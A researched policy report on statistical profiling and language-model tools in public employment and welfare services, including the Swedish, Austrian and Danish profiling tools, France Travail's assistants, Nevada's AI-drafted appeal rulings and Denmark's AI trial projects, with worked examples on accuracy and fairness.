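The last column shows what people usually mean by a model's accuracy. It is a poor guide, because it is highest in the row where the model misses most of the people it is supposed to find. A rule that flagged nobody would sort 80% of jobseekers correctly, the same share as the model in the middle row. *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023), a policy brief from an EU research project, criticises services for publishing accuracy figures without explaining the method, and says many of these figures don't capture how often the model fails to identify people at high risk.

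A service can choose its threshold by comparing costs. In an invented example, early coaching costs 1,000 euros and saves 4,000 when it goes to someone who would otherwise stay unemployed. If coaching works equally well for everyone in that position, it pays for itself above a risk of 1,000/4,000, or 25%. In practice, the budget may determine the threshold. A service that flags 240 people but has only 100 places has to raise its threshold, even if coaching all 240 would save money.

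### Sweden: too near, suitable or too far

Sweden's employment service built a tool to steer enrolment in Prepare and Match, a programme in which independent providers train or guide jobseekers. The pilot began in 32 municipalities in March 2020, according to *Krom* (Bennmarker, Lundin and colleagues, 2021), and the programme went national the following year.

The most thorough outside account is Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson's *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (2024). The agency refused to let them examine the model, so they worked from the agency's documents and published figures and from 15 interviews with staff. The model is a neural network that estimates a jobseeker's chance of having a job within six months. The agency trained it on 1.1 million profiles from a ten-year period. Its 26 types of input include age, sex, education and past unemployment, along with the income, education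 and citizenship of people in the jobseeker's postal area.

That estimate leaves out how long the person has currently been unemployed, although this is one of the best predictors. A second step combines the estimated chance of a job with the number of days out of work and puts the person in one of three categories: too near the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far away. Someone who has been unemployed for two weeks and has a 40% chance is too near. Someone who has been unemployed for 500 days and has a 50% chance gets a place. A long-term unemployed person with a 45% chance is put in the same "too far away" category as one with a 5% chance, despite having narrowly missed a place.

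The agency adjusts the thresholds to fit its budget and its targets for participant numbers. The system sometimes randomly reverses results close to a threshold so that the agency can study the programme's effects. In the original version, caseworkers formally made the decision, but they were instructed in their guidelines to mainly follow the recommendation, and they had to contact a special working group to override a "no".

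The agency reported that the tool sorted 68% of past cases correctly and called this relatively high. Berman and colleagues point out that random sorting would have been right in 57% of cases, and that classing everyone as in need of support would have been right in 82%, because most registered jobseekers don't find work within six months. The comparison with 82% is a little unfair, since the agency couldn't afford to support everyone. But the 68% measures only how well the tool separated people who need support from people who don't. The agency published nothing on how well the tool separated "suitable" from "too far away", the distinction that decides whether a person in need gets into the programme.

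Good sorting is also of limited value when the programme itself is weak. *En effektutvärdering av arbetsförmedling med fristående leverantörer* (2024), an evaluation by Sweden's labour-market research institute IFAU, compared jobseekers assigned by chance to Prepare and Match with others who received different help. The programme cost more and mostly did not improve results in work or education.

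### How the Swedish decisions read to jobseekers

A jobseeker who got a place received a letter with an automatically generated explanation, and the agency instructed caseworkers not to change the wording. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a linguistic study of these letters, translates a typical one. In it, the agency writes that it has used statistics to assess "how near you are to the job market" and that a supervisor at one of the programme's providers will help most. It lists unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time as the main contributing factors. People who were turned down got a written explanation only if they asked for one.

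Such a letter is hard to act on because it doesn't give any factor's value or indicate whether the factor raised or lowered the person's chances. It also omits the thresholds, so a jobseeker who loses a place because the agency has tightened its budget reads only about their own distance from the job market.

The list of factors can be wrong as well. Unemployment duration always comes first because programmers fixed it there, even though the letter presents the list as specific to the case. The agency ranks the other factors with LIME, which builds a simple model that approximates the neural network for similar cases and uses that model's weights. LIME can produce different rankings for the same prediction. Because it explains only the estimated job chance, it can also list a factor as a reason for a decision that the factor weighed against. For example, a 50-year-old who has been out of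 work for two weeks might have an estimated chance of 40%, lowered by her age. The system puts her in "too near" because two weeks is so short, but lists her age among the reasons.

The study contrasts this with a decision letter from Sweden's social insurance agency. The agency explains that a person receiving half disability compensation has worked 24 hours a week for over three months, which is more than half time, so the compensation must fall. The recipient can reply that the hours are wrong, but a jobseeker given "city of residence" as an explanation has nothing to dispute.

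This vagueness might be a fair price for a more accurate model, but the agency's own tests suggest that it wasn't buying much. A plain linear model reached 66% and a slightly more elaborate one 74%, compared with 68% for the neural network. (The simpler models predict how long unemployment will last, so the comparison is not exact.)

The agency changed the procedure when it launched a second version of the programme in April 2023. *Slutrapport uppdrag med anledning av en reformerad arbetsmarknadspolitisk verksamhet*, Arbetsförmedlingen's report to the government that October, describes the score as now one part of what the caseworker considers in an overall assessment. That assessment decides the outcome, whether the tool's result is yes or no.

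### Austria: high, medium and low chances

Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned a model that outsiders could at least partly read. It estimates a jobseeker's chances from how earlier jobseekers with the same combination of characteristics fared. Documentation published by its developers in 2018 describes two forecasts. People with at least a 66% chance of working for three months within the next seven go into the high group. People with less than a 25% chance of working for six months within the next two years go into the low group, and everyone else goes into the middle group. *Better Together?* (2024), an experiment on how lay people discuss such systems, used a mock newspaper article with the same three-way split and 66% threshold.

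The AMS planned to focus its more expensive measures on the middle group. It expected people in the high group to find work mostly on their own, and it planned cheaper support for the low group.

The variables include sex, age, citizenship, education, health impairments, occupation, previous employment, earlier dealings with the AMS and the state of the local labour market. They also include care duties, which the model counts only for women. The 2018 documentation gives one variant of the short-term forecast as a logistic regression. It predicts the chance of finding work, so a negative weight lowers that predicted chance. The weight is −0.14 for being a woman, −0.15 for care duties and −0.70 for being over 50.

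Those first two weights can move someone across a threshold, even though they look small. A man with a 68% chance has odds of 0.68/0.32, or about 2.13. For a woman with care duties and an otherwise identical record, the two weights multiply those odds by *e* to the power of −0.29, or about 0.75, which gives odds of 1.59 and a chance of 61%. He is in the high group and she is in the middle one.

In this example, the model's treatment of sex gets her *more* help. At the other end of the scale, a similar deduction in the two-year forecast, based on the same fact about the labour market, could lower a woman's score from 26% to below 25% and get her less help.

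The AMS put the model's accuracy at roughly 80 to 85%. As the example of the 1,000 jobseekers shows, such a figure means little without knowing how many people are in each group and what kinds of mistakes the model makes. Critics cited in the EU project's brief objected to the system's gender bias, its use of sensitive information and how little of it the public could see. Austria's data protection authority blocked the national rollout in 2020, and the dispute went to the courts.

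### What caseworkers never write down

All these models depend on what someone has recorded. Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *We Would Never Write That Down*, investigated what a Danish job centre leaves out of its records. They observed and interviewed seven caseworkers there during four weeks spread over seven months from autumn 2018. Kickbusch (2021), in *Research suggests that predictive modelling is not a good replacement for caseworkers’*, identifies the municipality as Gladsaxe, near Copenhagen.

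Danish law had two main categories for people on cash benefits. People in group 2.2 counted as ready to take a job within three months and had to apply for work. People in group 2.3 had other problems and counted as ready only for "activation measures", such as training. To put someone in 2.3, a caseworker needed documents, usually medical records, which could take a long time to arrive. One caseworker told the researchers, "You have to be almost dead before you can become a 2.3". Another had a client in 2.2 who had not worked for eight years. The caseworker was sure that something was wrong but lacked the documents to move him to 2.3.

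So the caseworkers made up finer categories and used them among themselves. A "light" or "good" 2.2 could work. A "heavy" 2.2 was someone who didn't really belong in the group, and a "coming" 2.3 was waiting for documents. These labels affected what happened to people. One caseworker invited only "the best 2.3's" to a course on job skills. Another let a struggling client send two applications a fortnight instead of the two a week the law required, because a sanction would have broken her.

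The caseworkers didn't enter any of this into the computer, and they had good reasons. Clients have a right to read their files and wouldn't want to find themselves described as "heavy". Outsiders might misread a label that colleagues understood. A written label could also stay on file for years after the client had changed.

A model trained on the centre's records would therefore learn to classify the man with eight years out of work as ready for a job. The records of outcomes were patchy too. Computer scientists on the same project tried to predict long-term unemployment from the centre's data, but they often could not tell whether a case had ended with a job, because the most common recorded reasons for closing a person's period in a group were "other" and a move to another group.

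Some Danish researchers go further and question the outcome that the scores predict. In University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers*, Naja Holten Møller argues that a job is not always the right goal for someone at a job centre, and that the most vulnerable may gain more from a quick answer about how long their case will take. Caseworkers in a related design project also asked for a tool to predict waiting times, such as the wait for medical records, so that they could use the software to examine the organisation instead of the client.

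The Gladsaxe study shows convincingly that the records omit things caseworkers rely on, but not that adding them would improve the predictions. One Swedish test suggests that it might not. When Sweden's agency added caseworkers' ratings of each jobseeker's motivation, social skills and competence at work to its simple statistical model, the predictions got no better. A Danish model improved a lot when it included jobseekers' own answers. Their estimate of how long they would be unemployed was the most useful variable, and anyone who doubted they would find work got a predicted risk of 83% regardless of everything else. The most valuable missing information may be what jobseekers themselves think, which a short questionnaire can collect. Sweden's agency chose not to ask them, and one manager told Berman and colleagues that an assessment should rest on data the agency actually knows.

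### Caseworkers make predictions too

A caseworker who decides that a client needs no help yet is also making an implicit forecast. Comparisons between caseworkers and models are rare. In the clearest one, Sweden's employment agency asked caseworkers to predict how long jobseekers would take to find work, and compared their answers with the predictions of a ten-variable linear model. The model identified about 60% of the people who went on to have long spells of unemployment, while the caseworkers identified about 10%. The model also wrongly flagged about 15% of the others, compared with about 3% for the caseworkers. There was no clear difference for shorter spells.

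The caseworkers and the model were in effect using different thresholds, so the result is less bad for the caseworkers than it first looks. At their rates, caseworkers assessing the 1,000 jobseekers from earlier would find 20 of the 200, miss the other 180 and wrongly flag 24 people. They would sort just under 80% correctly, practically the same as the model.

A fairer comparison holds the number of wrong flags constant. If the service picked a fifth of the model's 240 flags at random, it would have 24 right and 24 wrong, while the caseworkers had 20 right and 24 wrong. On this crude test, the model does only slightly better. A stricter threshold would probably do better than a random fifth, but the published figures don't show by how much. The study does show that caseworkers very rarely predict a long spell of unemployment. They may be unable to foresee one, or reluctant to give up on someone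 they have just met.

Caseworkers can also be too pessimistic. Körtner and Bonoli cite a 2015 study by Arni and Schiprowski of jobseekers whose profiling score was more optimistic than their caseworker's prediction. The study found that profiling raised these people's chances of leaving unemployment within three, six and nine months.

The service will use the model to support caseworkers, so it is more useful to compare caseworkers with and without the score than to compare caseworkers against the model. Berman and colleagues found that nobody in Sweden had made the first comparison.

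### When is a score fair?

Critics of profiling often argue that a model trained on data from a discriminatory labour market will reproduce the discrimination. Testing this requires a definition of fairness, and the obvious definitions conflict with one another.

One of them requires equal error rates: the model should find the same share of future long-term unemployed in every group and wrongly flag the same share of everyone else. Another requires that a flag mean the same thing for everyone, so that flagged people in each group run the same risk. Let *t* be the share of the long-term unemployed whom the model finds, *f* the share of others it wrongly flags, and *r* the share of the group who will become long-term unemployed. Then

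$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{t\,r}{t\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

With *t* at 60% and *f* at 15%, flags are right half the time in a group where 20% become long-term unemployed. In a group where 40% do, the same error rates make flags right 73% of the time. Developers can equalise either the error rates or the share of flags that are right, but not both, unless the groups have the same underlying risk or the model never errs. Körtner and Bonoli describe the same problem with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Critics showed that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and others replied that its predictions were equally valid for both.

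Berman and colleagues tested Sweden's tool for equal error rates. "Flagged" here means the tool assessed the person as needing support. They estimated the figures in the last column because the agency had not kept the original data.

| Group | Flagged, of those still unemployed after six months | Flagged, of those who had found work |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 67% | about 26% |
| Men | 67% | about 32% |
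| Young people | 47% | about 19% |
| Over 50 | 72% | about 32% |
| Born in Sweden | 54% | about 20% |
| Born abroad | 76% | about 48% |
| Without disabilities | 62% | about 28% |
| With disabilities | 87% | about 79% |

They judge the tool fair by sex but not by age or disability. It classed more than half of the young people who needed support as close enough to the job market to manage alone. It is harder to say whether the tool favoured disabled jobseekers. The published rates imply that roughly nine in ten of them were still unemployed after six months, so almost any model would flag most of them. A flagged person could either get a place on the programme or be judged "too far away" and kept out.

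The agency later found that, among participants whom the tool had rated as having similar prospects, older people did worse than younger ones, foreign-born women worse than foreign-born men, and people with disabilities worse than those without. In its report, the agency gives several possible explanations, including that providers are better at helping some groups than others and that the tool's estimates were wrong for certain groups. If the estimates were wrong, the tool overestimated the prospects of groups that critics expect such tools to rate too low.

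Körtner and Bonoli reply to the critics that discrimination by employers makes it harder to find work, so a tool meant to identify people at risk should take it into account. If employers reject applicants with foreign names, a model that ignores origin will overestimate those applicants' chances, and the employment service will leave them to search alone for longer.

This reply is persuasive as long as a high risk brings more help, as in Ireland and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, which give priority to the people at highest risk. It fails when a poor score brings less help, as it would have for Austria's low group, because the service then adds its own disadvantage to the one employers created. Removing sex or origin from the model would not settle the matter, since part-time work and gaps in employment carry much of the same information. It makes more sense to examine how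 the service treats each group.

### How far the tools have spread

About half of the public employment services in OECD countries use AI, according to the 2024 OECD working paper *A new dawn for public employment services*. Several have done so for a decade. The most common use is matching jobseekers with vacancies.

Europe's network of employment services has a more detailed count. Pieterson (2025), in *Opportunities of AI within PES processes and services*, surveyed 11 services in October and November 2023 and found 34 applications of AI or advanced analytics, 22 of them in regular use. Sweden, France and Flanders accounted for 17 of those 22, while most of the others were working on one project each. Profiling was the most common use in this survey, closely followed by career guidance. Pieterson counted applications in services selected for their plans or experience with AI, whereas the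 OECD covered many more countries, so the two reports don't necessarily contradict each other.

Profiling is a popular first project because it is relatively simple, it needs few variables, and the scores usually stay inside the organisation. Systems vary widely. Estonia leaves caseworkers full discretion over how to use the score. Flanders includes data on which vacancies a jobseeker has clicked. Poland introduced a three-category system in 2014 and abandoned it in 2019, after a review found that it breached the constitution.

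Much less is known about results. Körtner and Bonoli found evidence that profiling shortened the time people spent on unemployment insurance in the United States, but most other projects had not published any effects on employment. Pieterson likewise reports that the European services' positive results were based on "soft" indicators.

Both surveys are now at least two years old, and language models have changed a lot since then. In late 2023 Pieterson found very few generative tools in employment services. One exception was the Berufsinfomat, a careers chatbot from the Austrian AMS, which went live in January 2024. The AMS's profiling model was still before the courts.

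## Recommending employment measures and drafting benefit decisions

A profiling score can show that the 54-year-old warehouse worker may need help, but not whether a forklift course, coaching or a work placement would suit her best, or whether any of them would help. To choose, her caseworker needs to know the effect of each measure, which is the difference between her outcome with it and without it.

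### The person at highest risk may gain least

Write *y*₀ for a person's chance of finding a job within six months without a measure, and *y*₁ for the chance with it. Then

$$\text{risk} = 1 - y_0, \qquad \text{effect} = y_1 - y_0$$

Suppose an employment service has one place left on a coaching course and three people who could take it. The figures are invented.

| Jobseeker | Chance without coaching | Chance with coaching | Risk | Effect |
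|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer waiting for back surgery | 10% | 12% | 90% | 2 points |
| Cleaner who has never written a CV | 40% | 60% | 60% | 20 points |
| Accountant laid off last week | 80% | 83% | 20% | 3 points |

The roofer has the highest risk but gains the least from coaching, which can't do much for him before his operation. A service that ranks people by risk gives him the place anyway. Over a hundred such choices, this would lead to two extra jobs, compared with twenty if the service chose the cleaner each time.

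Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, a study from Uppsala University, builds this conflict into a model. A government wants to help the people most at risk, and it also wants as many people as possible in work. The value it gets from giving someone a place is

$$\alpha\,(1-y_0) + (1-\alpha)\,(y_1-y_0)$$

where *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on need. In the example, the roofer gets the place if *α* is above 0.375, and the cleaner gets it if *α* is lower. Choosing the roofer isn't necessarily a mistake, since a government may want to put the worst-off first and the course may give him something other than a job. But a service that ranks purely by risk has in effect set *α* to 1, whether or not anyone there meant to.

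The two rankings agree at every budget only if the effect falls steadily as a person's chance of a job rises. Rambjer contrasts this with bail decisions in criminal courts. Detention stops a defendant from offending before trial, so it prevents the most crime where the risk is highest, and predicting the risk is enough to rank defendants. Coaching doesn't necessarily help the jobseekers at highest risk the most. Earlier studies tended to find larger effects for jobseekers at higher risk, but they compared groups as broad as "above the median" and "below the median", so they could easily have missed a case like the roofer's.

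Employment services mostly predict risk because effects are much harder to learn. Nobody observes the same person both with and without a course. Comparing people who took it with people who didn't is misleading if caseworkers send their most motivated clients, so a service needs either random assignment or very detailed records of how caseworkers choose. It also needs more people. Estimating the risk for one type of jobseeker to within about five percentage points takes roughly 400 cases. Estimating the effect of one measure on that type with the same precision takes about 1,500, half of them randomly assigned to the measure, and the service has to repeat this for each additional measure.

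Good recommendations don't help jobseekers if caseworkers ignore them. Rambjer cites a randomised pilot by Behncke and colleagues (2006), who gave some caseworkers but not others a statistical tool for choosing programmes. Jobseekers' employment did not differ significantly between the groups, because the caseworkers with the tool mostly didn't follow it. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether the tool's recommendations were good.

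### What Swedish caseworkers changed

Rambjer's own evidence comes from the first version of Sweden's profiling tool. The study covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. In each, the caseworker either left the jobseeker to search alone or assigned a programme. Caseworkers saw the tool's recommended category but not the score behind it.

Newly registered jobseekers picked a free time slot for a remote meeting, and the agency then assigned the slots to caseworkers more or less at random. This was close to an experiment, because caseworkers had similar clients and differences in those clients' outcomes should come from the caseworkers' decisions. Private providers did the coaching and a separate unit did the monitoring, so caseworkers had few other ways to affect clients' chances.

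To compare the caseworkers with the tool, Rambjer had to estimate what would have happened if they had always followed it. But when a caseworker sends someone on a programme, nobody finds out whether that person would have found work alone. Rambjer therefore used the variation between caseworkers, some of whom assign far fewer programmes than others. Suppose that, among people scoring above some cut-off, caseworkers who left 80% to search alone saw 62% of them find work, and caseworkers who left 90% alone saw 60%. Extending a straight line through these points to 100% gives 58%, an estimate of the job-finding rate if everyone in the group had searched alone. The actual method repeats this for many cut-offs. It assumes the line stays straight beyond the data, but the extension is short because the most hands-off caseworkers left 97% of their clients alone.

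Good sorting leaves people to search by themselves only if they will find work without help. By that standard the tool beat the caseworkers, but neither did very well. For every 1,000 people left to search by themselves, a random choice would have included about 556 who found full-time work within six months. The tool's original score would have included 28 more. The agency's thresholds, which favoured people who had already been unemployed for a long time, cut that advantage by 10, to 18, and the caseworkers' changes cut it by another 13, to 5. (One sentence in the paper puts the caseworkers slightly below chance, but its table and other figures put them above.) Only one caseworker in five did better than the tool with the agency's thresholds.

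Clients of the caseworkers who overruled the tool more often found fewer jobs in total. They should have found more if the caseworkers were giving up some accuracy about need in order to send people where programmes would help most. Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases on average. Compared with never departing from it, that lowered full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points and earnings by about 3%. After twelve months, the estimated loss of jobs was smaller and could be due to chance, although earnings were still about 3% lower. Training courses keep people busy at first and may help them find work only after a year or more, so this follow-up is too short to settle whether the caseworkers' choices were bad ones.

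The caseworkers' reasons make the result look less like poor judgement. The agency required an explanation whenever a caseworker rejected a recommendation for job-search assistance. When caseworkers said the person had a good chance of finding a job anyway, about 62% did, more than the 56% expected from a random choice. When the person had declined to take part, about 24% found a job. Caseworkers were supposed to consider people's wishes but could assign a programme against those wishes, and in these cases giving way may have hurt people's chances of finding work.

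Other departures weren't really judgements. In 448 cases the jobseeker sat on a company's board, which ruled out the programme, and in 295 an organisation funded by employers and unions was already helping. Both groups found work at well below the average rate, so these cases count against the caseworkers in the comparison, even though a stricter official would have done the same. Such a comparison overstates an algorithm's performance if it counts recommendations that the rules forbid in the algorithm's favour.

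Rambjer also finds that the tool was biased against people born in Sweden, recommending programmes to 6.6% of them and 16.1% of immigrants. Caseworkers' changes narrowed the gap, bringing the rates to 12.7% and 15.3%. The changes reduced employment among the Swedish-born and made no measurable difference to immigrants' employment.

The finding of bias is the weakest part of the study. It assumes that programme places should be shared out in inverse proportion to each group's average job prospects, but a tool that picks people below a threshold will not do that even if it makes no mistakes. For example, job chances might average 60% in one group and 50% in the other, which is about the gap that Rambjer's figures imply. If the chances in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, a perfect model with a threshold of 30% would pick out 7% of the first group and 16%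 of the second, almost exactly the shares that Rambjer calls biased. The caseworkers may have corrected something that was not an error, which would also explain why the correction led to fewer people finding work.

This is still the best evidence that discretion can make the assignment of help worse. But Rambjer groups coaching, language lessons and vocational training together as "a programme", so the study can't show whether software would choose among them better than a caseworker. A programme may also have little effect on anyone, as IFAU found for Prepare and Match, and then choosing the right participants can't achieve much.

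### What language models do in a jobcentre

Employment services adopted language models mainly to deal with text. France Travail, the French public employment service, has gone further than most. According to Davies (2025), it works with the Paris company Mistral AI on ChatFT, a writing assistant, and MatchFT, which helps advisers match candidates to jobs.

Advisers can use AI tools before, during and after a meeting with a jobseeker. Beforehand, the adviser can ask for a summary of the person's history and interests, one of the uses that Mistral AI's *France Travail empowers job seekers with AI* (2026) describes. If the jobseeker asks whether his benefit will continue during a course, the adviser can put the question to a chatbot that looks up the rules. Afterwards, the adviser writes up the interview's conclusions, and a tool called Neo picks out what the jobseeker seems to intend and suggests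 updates to his record. If he later emails a question, ChatFT can draft the reply. The union federation Solidaires (2024) reports that trials of Neo and ChatFT began in two French regions in May 2024.

None of these steps decides anything, but the suggested updates deserve more attention than they are likely to get. If a jobseeker says that he once thought about gardening and the adviser accepts a suggestion to record it as a target occupation, the jobseeker may start receiving vacancies for gardeners. A wrong entry in a record is harder to spot than a strange email and can go unnoticed for months.

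France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, reported on the service's AI in January 2026. LeMagIT's *6 leçons de France Travail pour déployer l’IA avec succès* summarises the accounts: 27 applications in large-scale use, costs of 108 million euros from 2017 to 2025, and gains of 120 million "under favourable assumptions". If the gains were 10% lower, they would only cover the costs. The figures also include older tools, such as those that check job advertisements for illegal content or route emails, so they don't show whether language models pay for themselves.

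Clubic's *Derrière les algorithmes et l'IA de France Travail, des zones d'ombre* reports that in March 2025 more than half of the staff used AI, but only 9% used it every day. France Travail had also dropped 17 tools since 2017 because they weren't useful enough. Advisers use the time saved for other work, so it has not led to job cuts. Génération-NT's *L'IA chez France Travail* adds that the service wants to save the equivalent of 779 full-time posts by 2027, and that auditors found its data scattered and out of date. A language model's summary of an outdated file can read well and still be wrong. These figures measure money, time and use, but not whether jobseekers got better advice or found work sooner.

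Unions fear job cuts, according to Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). In October 2026 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published an internal document that it says proves the service is developing a language-model tool for checks on jobseekers (*France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle*, 2026). The audit had described the use of AI against fraud as marginal.

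Using the same technology for help and for enforcement could damage both. A jobseeker might tell an adviser that she has sent no applications this month because she is depressed, expecting support. If she thinks software will search the adviser's notes for breaches of her duties, she has good reason to keep quiet. Caseworkers in Gladsaxe, Denmark, already left such details out of the file to protect their clients.

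Utah uses a language model at an earlier stage, to collect the facts. Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a press release from the supplier, describes a system built on Google's Gemini that questions people who claim unemployment benefit. It then gives the official a summary, a timeline and relevant points of law. The state hopes to make fewer follow-up calls about why people left their jobs, but the release gives no measurements. As with PlanAssist, officials are most likely to miss mistakes of omission. For example, the software might never ask whether a claimant resigned because her employer stopped paying her.

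### Nevada's draft rulings

Nevada has gone further and had software built to draft the decision itself. Someone refused unemployment benefit by the state can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears evidence from all sides and issues a written ruling within 30 days. By the summer of 2024 the state had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding. That August it signed a contract with Google for a tool that reads the hearing transcript and documents, looks up the relevant law and drafts a ruling for the referee to approve.

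In its award entry *Transforming Public Service* (2025), Nevada's employment department (DETR) reports that the tool has cut the time to a decision by up to 75% and made rulings more consistent. It stresses that referees keep full authority over every decision.

Those results can't come from live cases, because six months later, in March 2026, the department was still testing the tool on old appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. It planned to start using the tool within weeks. The department's director admitted that getting it to rule accurately had taken much longer than expected. The state had spent about $1.1 million of the project's $2.6 million budget.

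The time saved depends heavily on the case. In 2024 The Nevada Independent reported that an employee took three hours on average to review a hearing and write the ruling, compared with five minutes for the software. The department now expects a person's review of the draft to add 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35, which would still save more than 80% of the three hours. But the department says simple appeals take as little as ten minutes without AI, and the new process would be slower for those.

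The contract requires the tool's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers, in nine cases out of ten. At that rate, 1,000 of every 10,000 drafts would be wrong, and the number of wrong decisions would depend on how many of those drafts the referees catch. The standard is also inexact, because referees may disagree about whether someone had a good reason to resign, and one may judge a draft wrong that another would have signed. Nevada could find out how much of the 10% comes from such disagreement by giving the same old appeals to two referees.

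In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to use all the documents in an appeal. The director says the department has fixed both problems. The second is more dangerous for the person appealing. A district court can correct a misread statute, but a lawyer from Nevada Legal Services explains in Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases* that it cannot replace a referee's judgement on questions of fact with its own. If the draft overlooks a doctor's note and the referee doesn't notice, the court may have to accept the finding that the claimant had no medical reason to leave.

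In Nevada, a referee hears the witnesses before the software writes anything, which is a safeguard many drafting systems lack. A referee who remembers the claimant describing her illness is more likely to notice if the draft leaves it out than someone who only has the file. This safeguard works best if the same referee reviews the draft soon after the hearing, and less well if a backlog delays the review.

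It is unclear whether the tool now drafts rulings in live appeals. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, says the department has rolled it out, but the department does not seem to have published any results since then.

### Case notes and professional judgement

Social casework often lacks the defined question and hearing record of an unemployment appeal. The closest test of a language model on such work comes from child welfare. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with an agency in a large Canadian city that suspected its caseworkers of staying involved with some families for too long. The researchers asked whether software could track a family's progress from the case notes.

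Each family and its caseworker draw up a service plan together. It lists long-term objectives, the activities that should lead to them and the reasons. In one paraphrased example, the objective is for a child to grow up with parents who handle conflict in a healthy way, and the activity is for a man in the family to learn to control his anger.

The researchers first used BERTopic, software that groups texts by theme, to compare the goals in the plans with caseworkers' regular notes. They then had a language model pick out the notes relevant to a family's goals, and labelled the same notes by hand to check its selections. Finally, they used the model to identify which themes appeared in those notes. Because the material is sensitive, they chose Meta's Llama 3.1, which they could run locally.

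The tools could help caseworkers follow a case and notice gaps, such as a goal that nobody had worked on. They failed to detect developments that take a social worker's training to recognise, although staff would most have wanted a warning about these.

The anger-management example shows why the two tasks differ. If a note records that the man has attended eight sessions, a model can match that to the activity in the plan and mark it as progress. But his attendance doesn't show whether the home is calmer, and the best evidence on that might be that the child has stopped answering questions when he is in the room. Employment casework has the same problem. Software can easily find that a jobseeker completed a confidence course, but someone who knows him has to judge whether he is any closer to coping with a job.

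Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so newer models may no longer fail in some of these ways. A newer model might well connect a child's silence with a change in the household if someone wrote both down, but it can't recover what the caseworker noticed and left out of the notes. To find out whether the model or the notes are the problem, an agency could give the same notes to a current model and to experienced social workers who have never met the family. If the social workers missed the same developments, a better model would be unlikely to help, and the agency would need to look at what its staff write down.

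## What happened to Denmark's forty public-sector AI trials

Between 2020 and 2022, a Danish national fund supported forty "signature projects", in which municipalities and regions tested AI on their own tasks, from reading X-rays to recommending employment measures. Some simple tools went into daily use, but no tool from the four projects in employment services did. Denmark has since changed the law to remove one of the obstacles those projects met, but the others remain.

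### Forty projects for 187 million kroner

The government set up the fund with KL, the association of Danish municipalities, and Danish Regions, which represents the regions that run the hospitals. It was worth 187 million kroner (about 25 million euros), according to Laage-Thomsen and Ratner in *Kunstig intelligens i den offentlige forvaltning*. The average project had 4.7 million kroner and was planned to last 2.3 years. Municipalities and regions each ran twenty projects. Nearly all the regional projects were in health. The municipal ones covered social services and care (eight), administration (five), employment (four) and climate (three).

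The partners wanted tools that could spread across the country, but they also wanted authorities to find out where AI doesn't work. A project whose tool failed could therefore still meet the second aim. The partners chose projects in three rounds, and in the later rounds they looked for more mature ideas that were more likely to spread. If the later projects did better, the selection may explain it as much as any progress in the technology.

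The main account of the results is *Evaluering af AI-signaturprojekter* (2024), an evaluation for Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, and its partners. Authorities and their suppliers or researchers developed 88% of the solutions specifically for the project, usually by training a model on the authority's own records. As Laage-Thomsen and Ratner note, no project worked with generative AI, the kind that writes new text. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how well a current language model would read a case file or draft a decision. They are better evidence of whether the records are usable, whether the law allows the tool, and whether caseworkers want it.

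### Copenhagen's building applications

Copenhagen wanted software to handle part of the work on building applications that PlanAssist now does in England. A typical Danish case took six to seven weeks, according to KL's *Kortere svartid på byggeansøgninger og hjælp til indsendelse af rette dokumenter*. The software would check each application for the necessary documents and alert the applicant immediately if any were missing. Applicants could still submit an application flagged as incomplete. The software would also show the case officer earlier decisions in similar cases, to save time, make decisions more consistent and help new staff learn the job. The project received 4 million kroner, and 18 other municipalities expressed interest in taking part.

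Neither tool went into use. In its 2020 Schrems II judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, which created problems for authorities using American cloud services. Copenhagen paused or cancelled both machine-learning modules while it worked out its response, according to *Bilag 1. Oversigt over signaturprojekterne*, the project overview that accompanies Laage-Thomsen and Ratner's article.

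The city did launch seven software robots, programs that carry out fixed steps in other computer systems. It reports that they save the work of five full-time staff, cut registration time by 18 minutes a case, and get a case ready for screening 1.2 days sooner. At about 1,500 working hours per person per year, the city would have to register 25,000 cases a year for the 18 minutes alone to save that much work, so much of the saving presumably comes from other tasks. For the applicant, 1.2 days is about 3% of a six-week wait.

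The evaluation counts this as one of its successful AI projects, although the AI never went live. Nobody learned whether showing officers similar past decisions would improve new ones. It might have helped a recruit see how the city usually treats roof terraces, or led them to copy a wrong decision. The legal obstacle was unrelated to that question and may be smaller today, since the EU approved a new arrangement for data transfers to the United States in 2023.

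### Four attempts in employment services

Danish jobseekers who miss a meeting or an activation measure can lose part of their benefit. Frederiksberg, a municipality surrounded by Copenhagen, wanted software to help caseworkers judge whether an absence should lead to a sanction, so that similar cases would be treated alike. But two absences can look the same in the records when one person overslept and the other was in hospital with a child. The more consistently caseworkers followed the tool, the more it would have worked like a rule. The project team concluded that it would replace the caseworker's discretion with a rule, which Danish administrative law generally forbids when a statute calls for an individual judgement.

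Frederiksberg then built a model to predict which jobseekers would be unemployed only briefly. The project faced two obstacles, the data protection authority's 2022 finding on profiling and a reform under which job centres no longer dealt with people during their first months out of work. Even if a statute had clearly permitted the job centre to use personal data in this way, it would have had few of the intended jobseekers left to score.

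Odense piloted a tool that recommended employment measures to caseworkers. It found previously unemployed people whose education and work experience were similar to the jobseeker's, looked up which measures they had received, and showed the caseworker three recommendations. The city stopped after the pilot because the tool lacked both sufficient statistical certainty and sufficient practical value.

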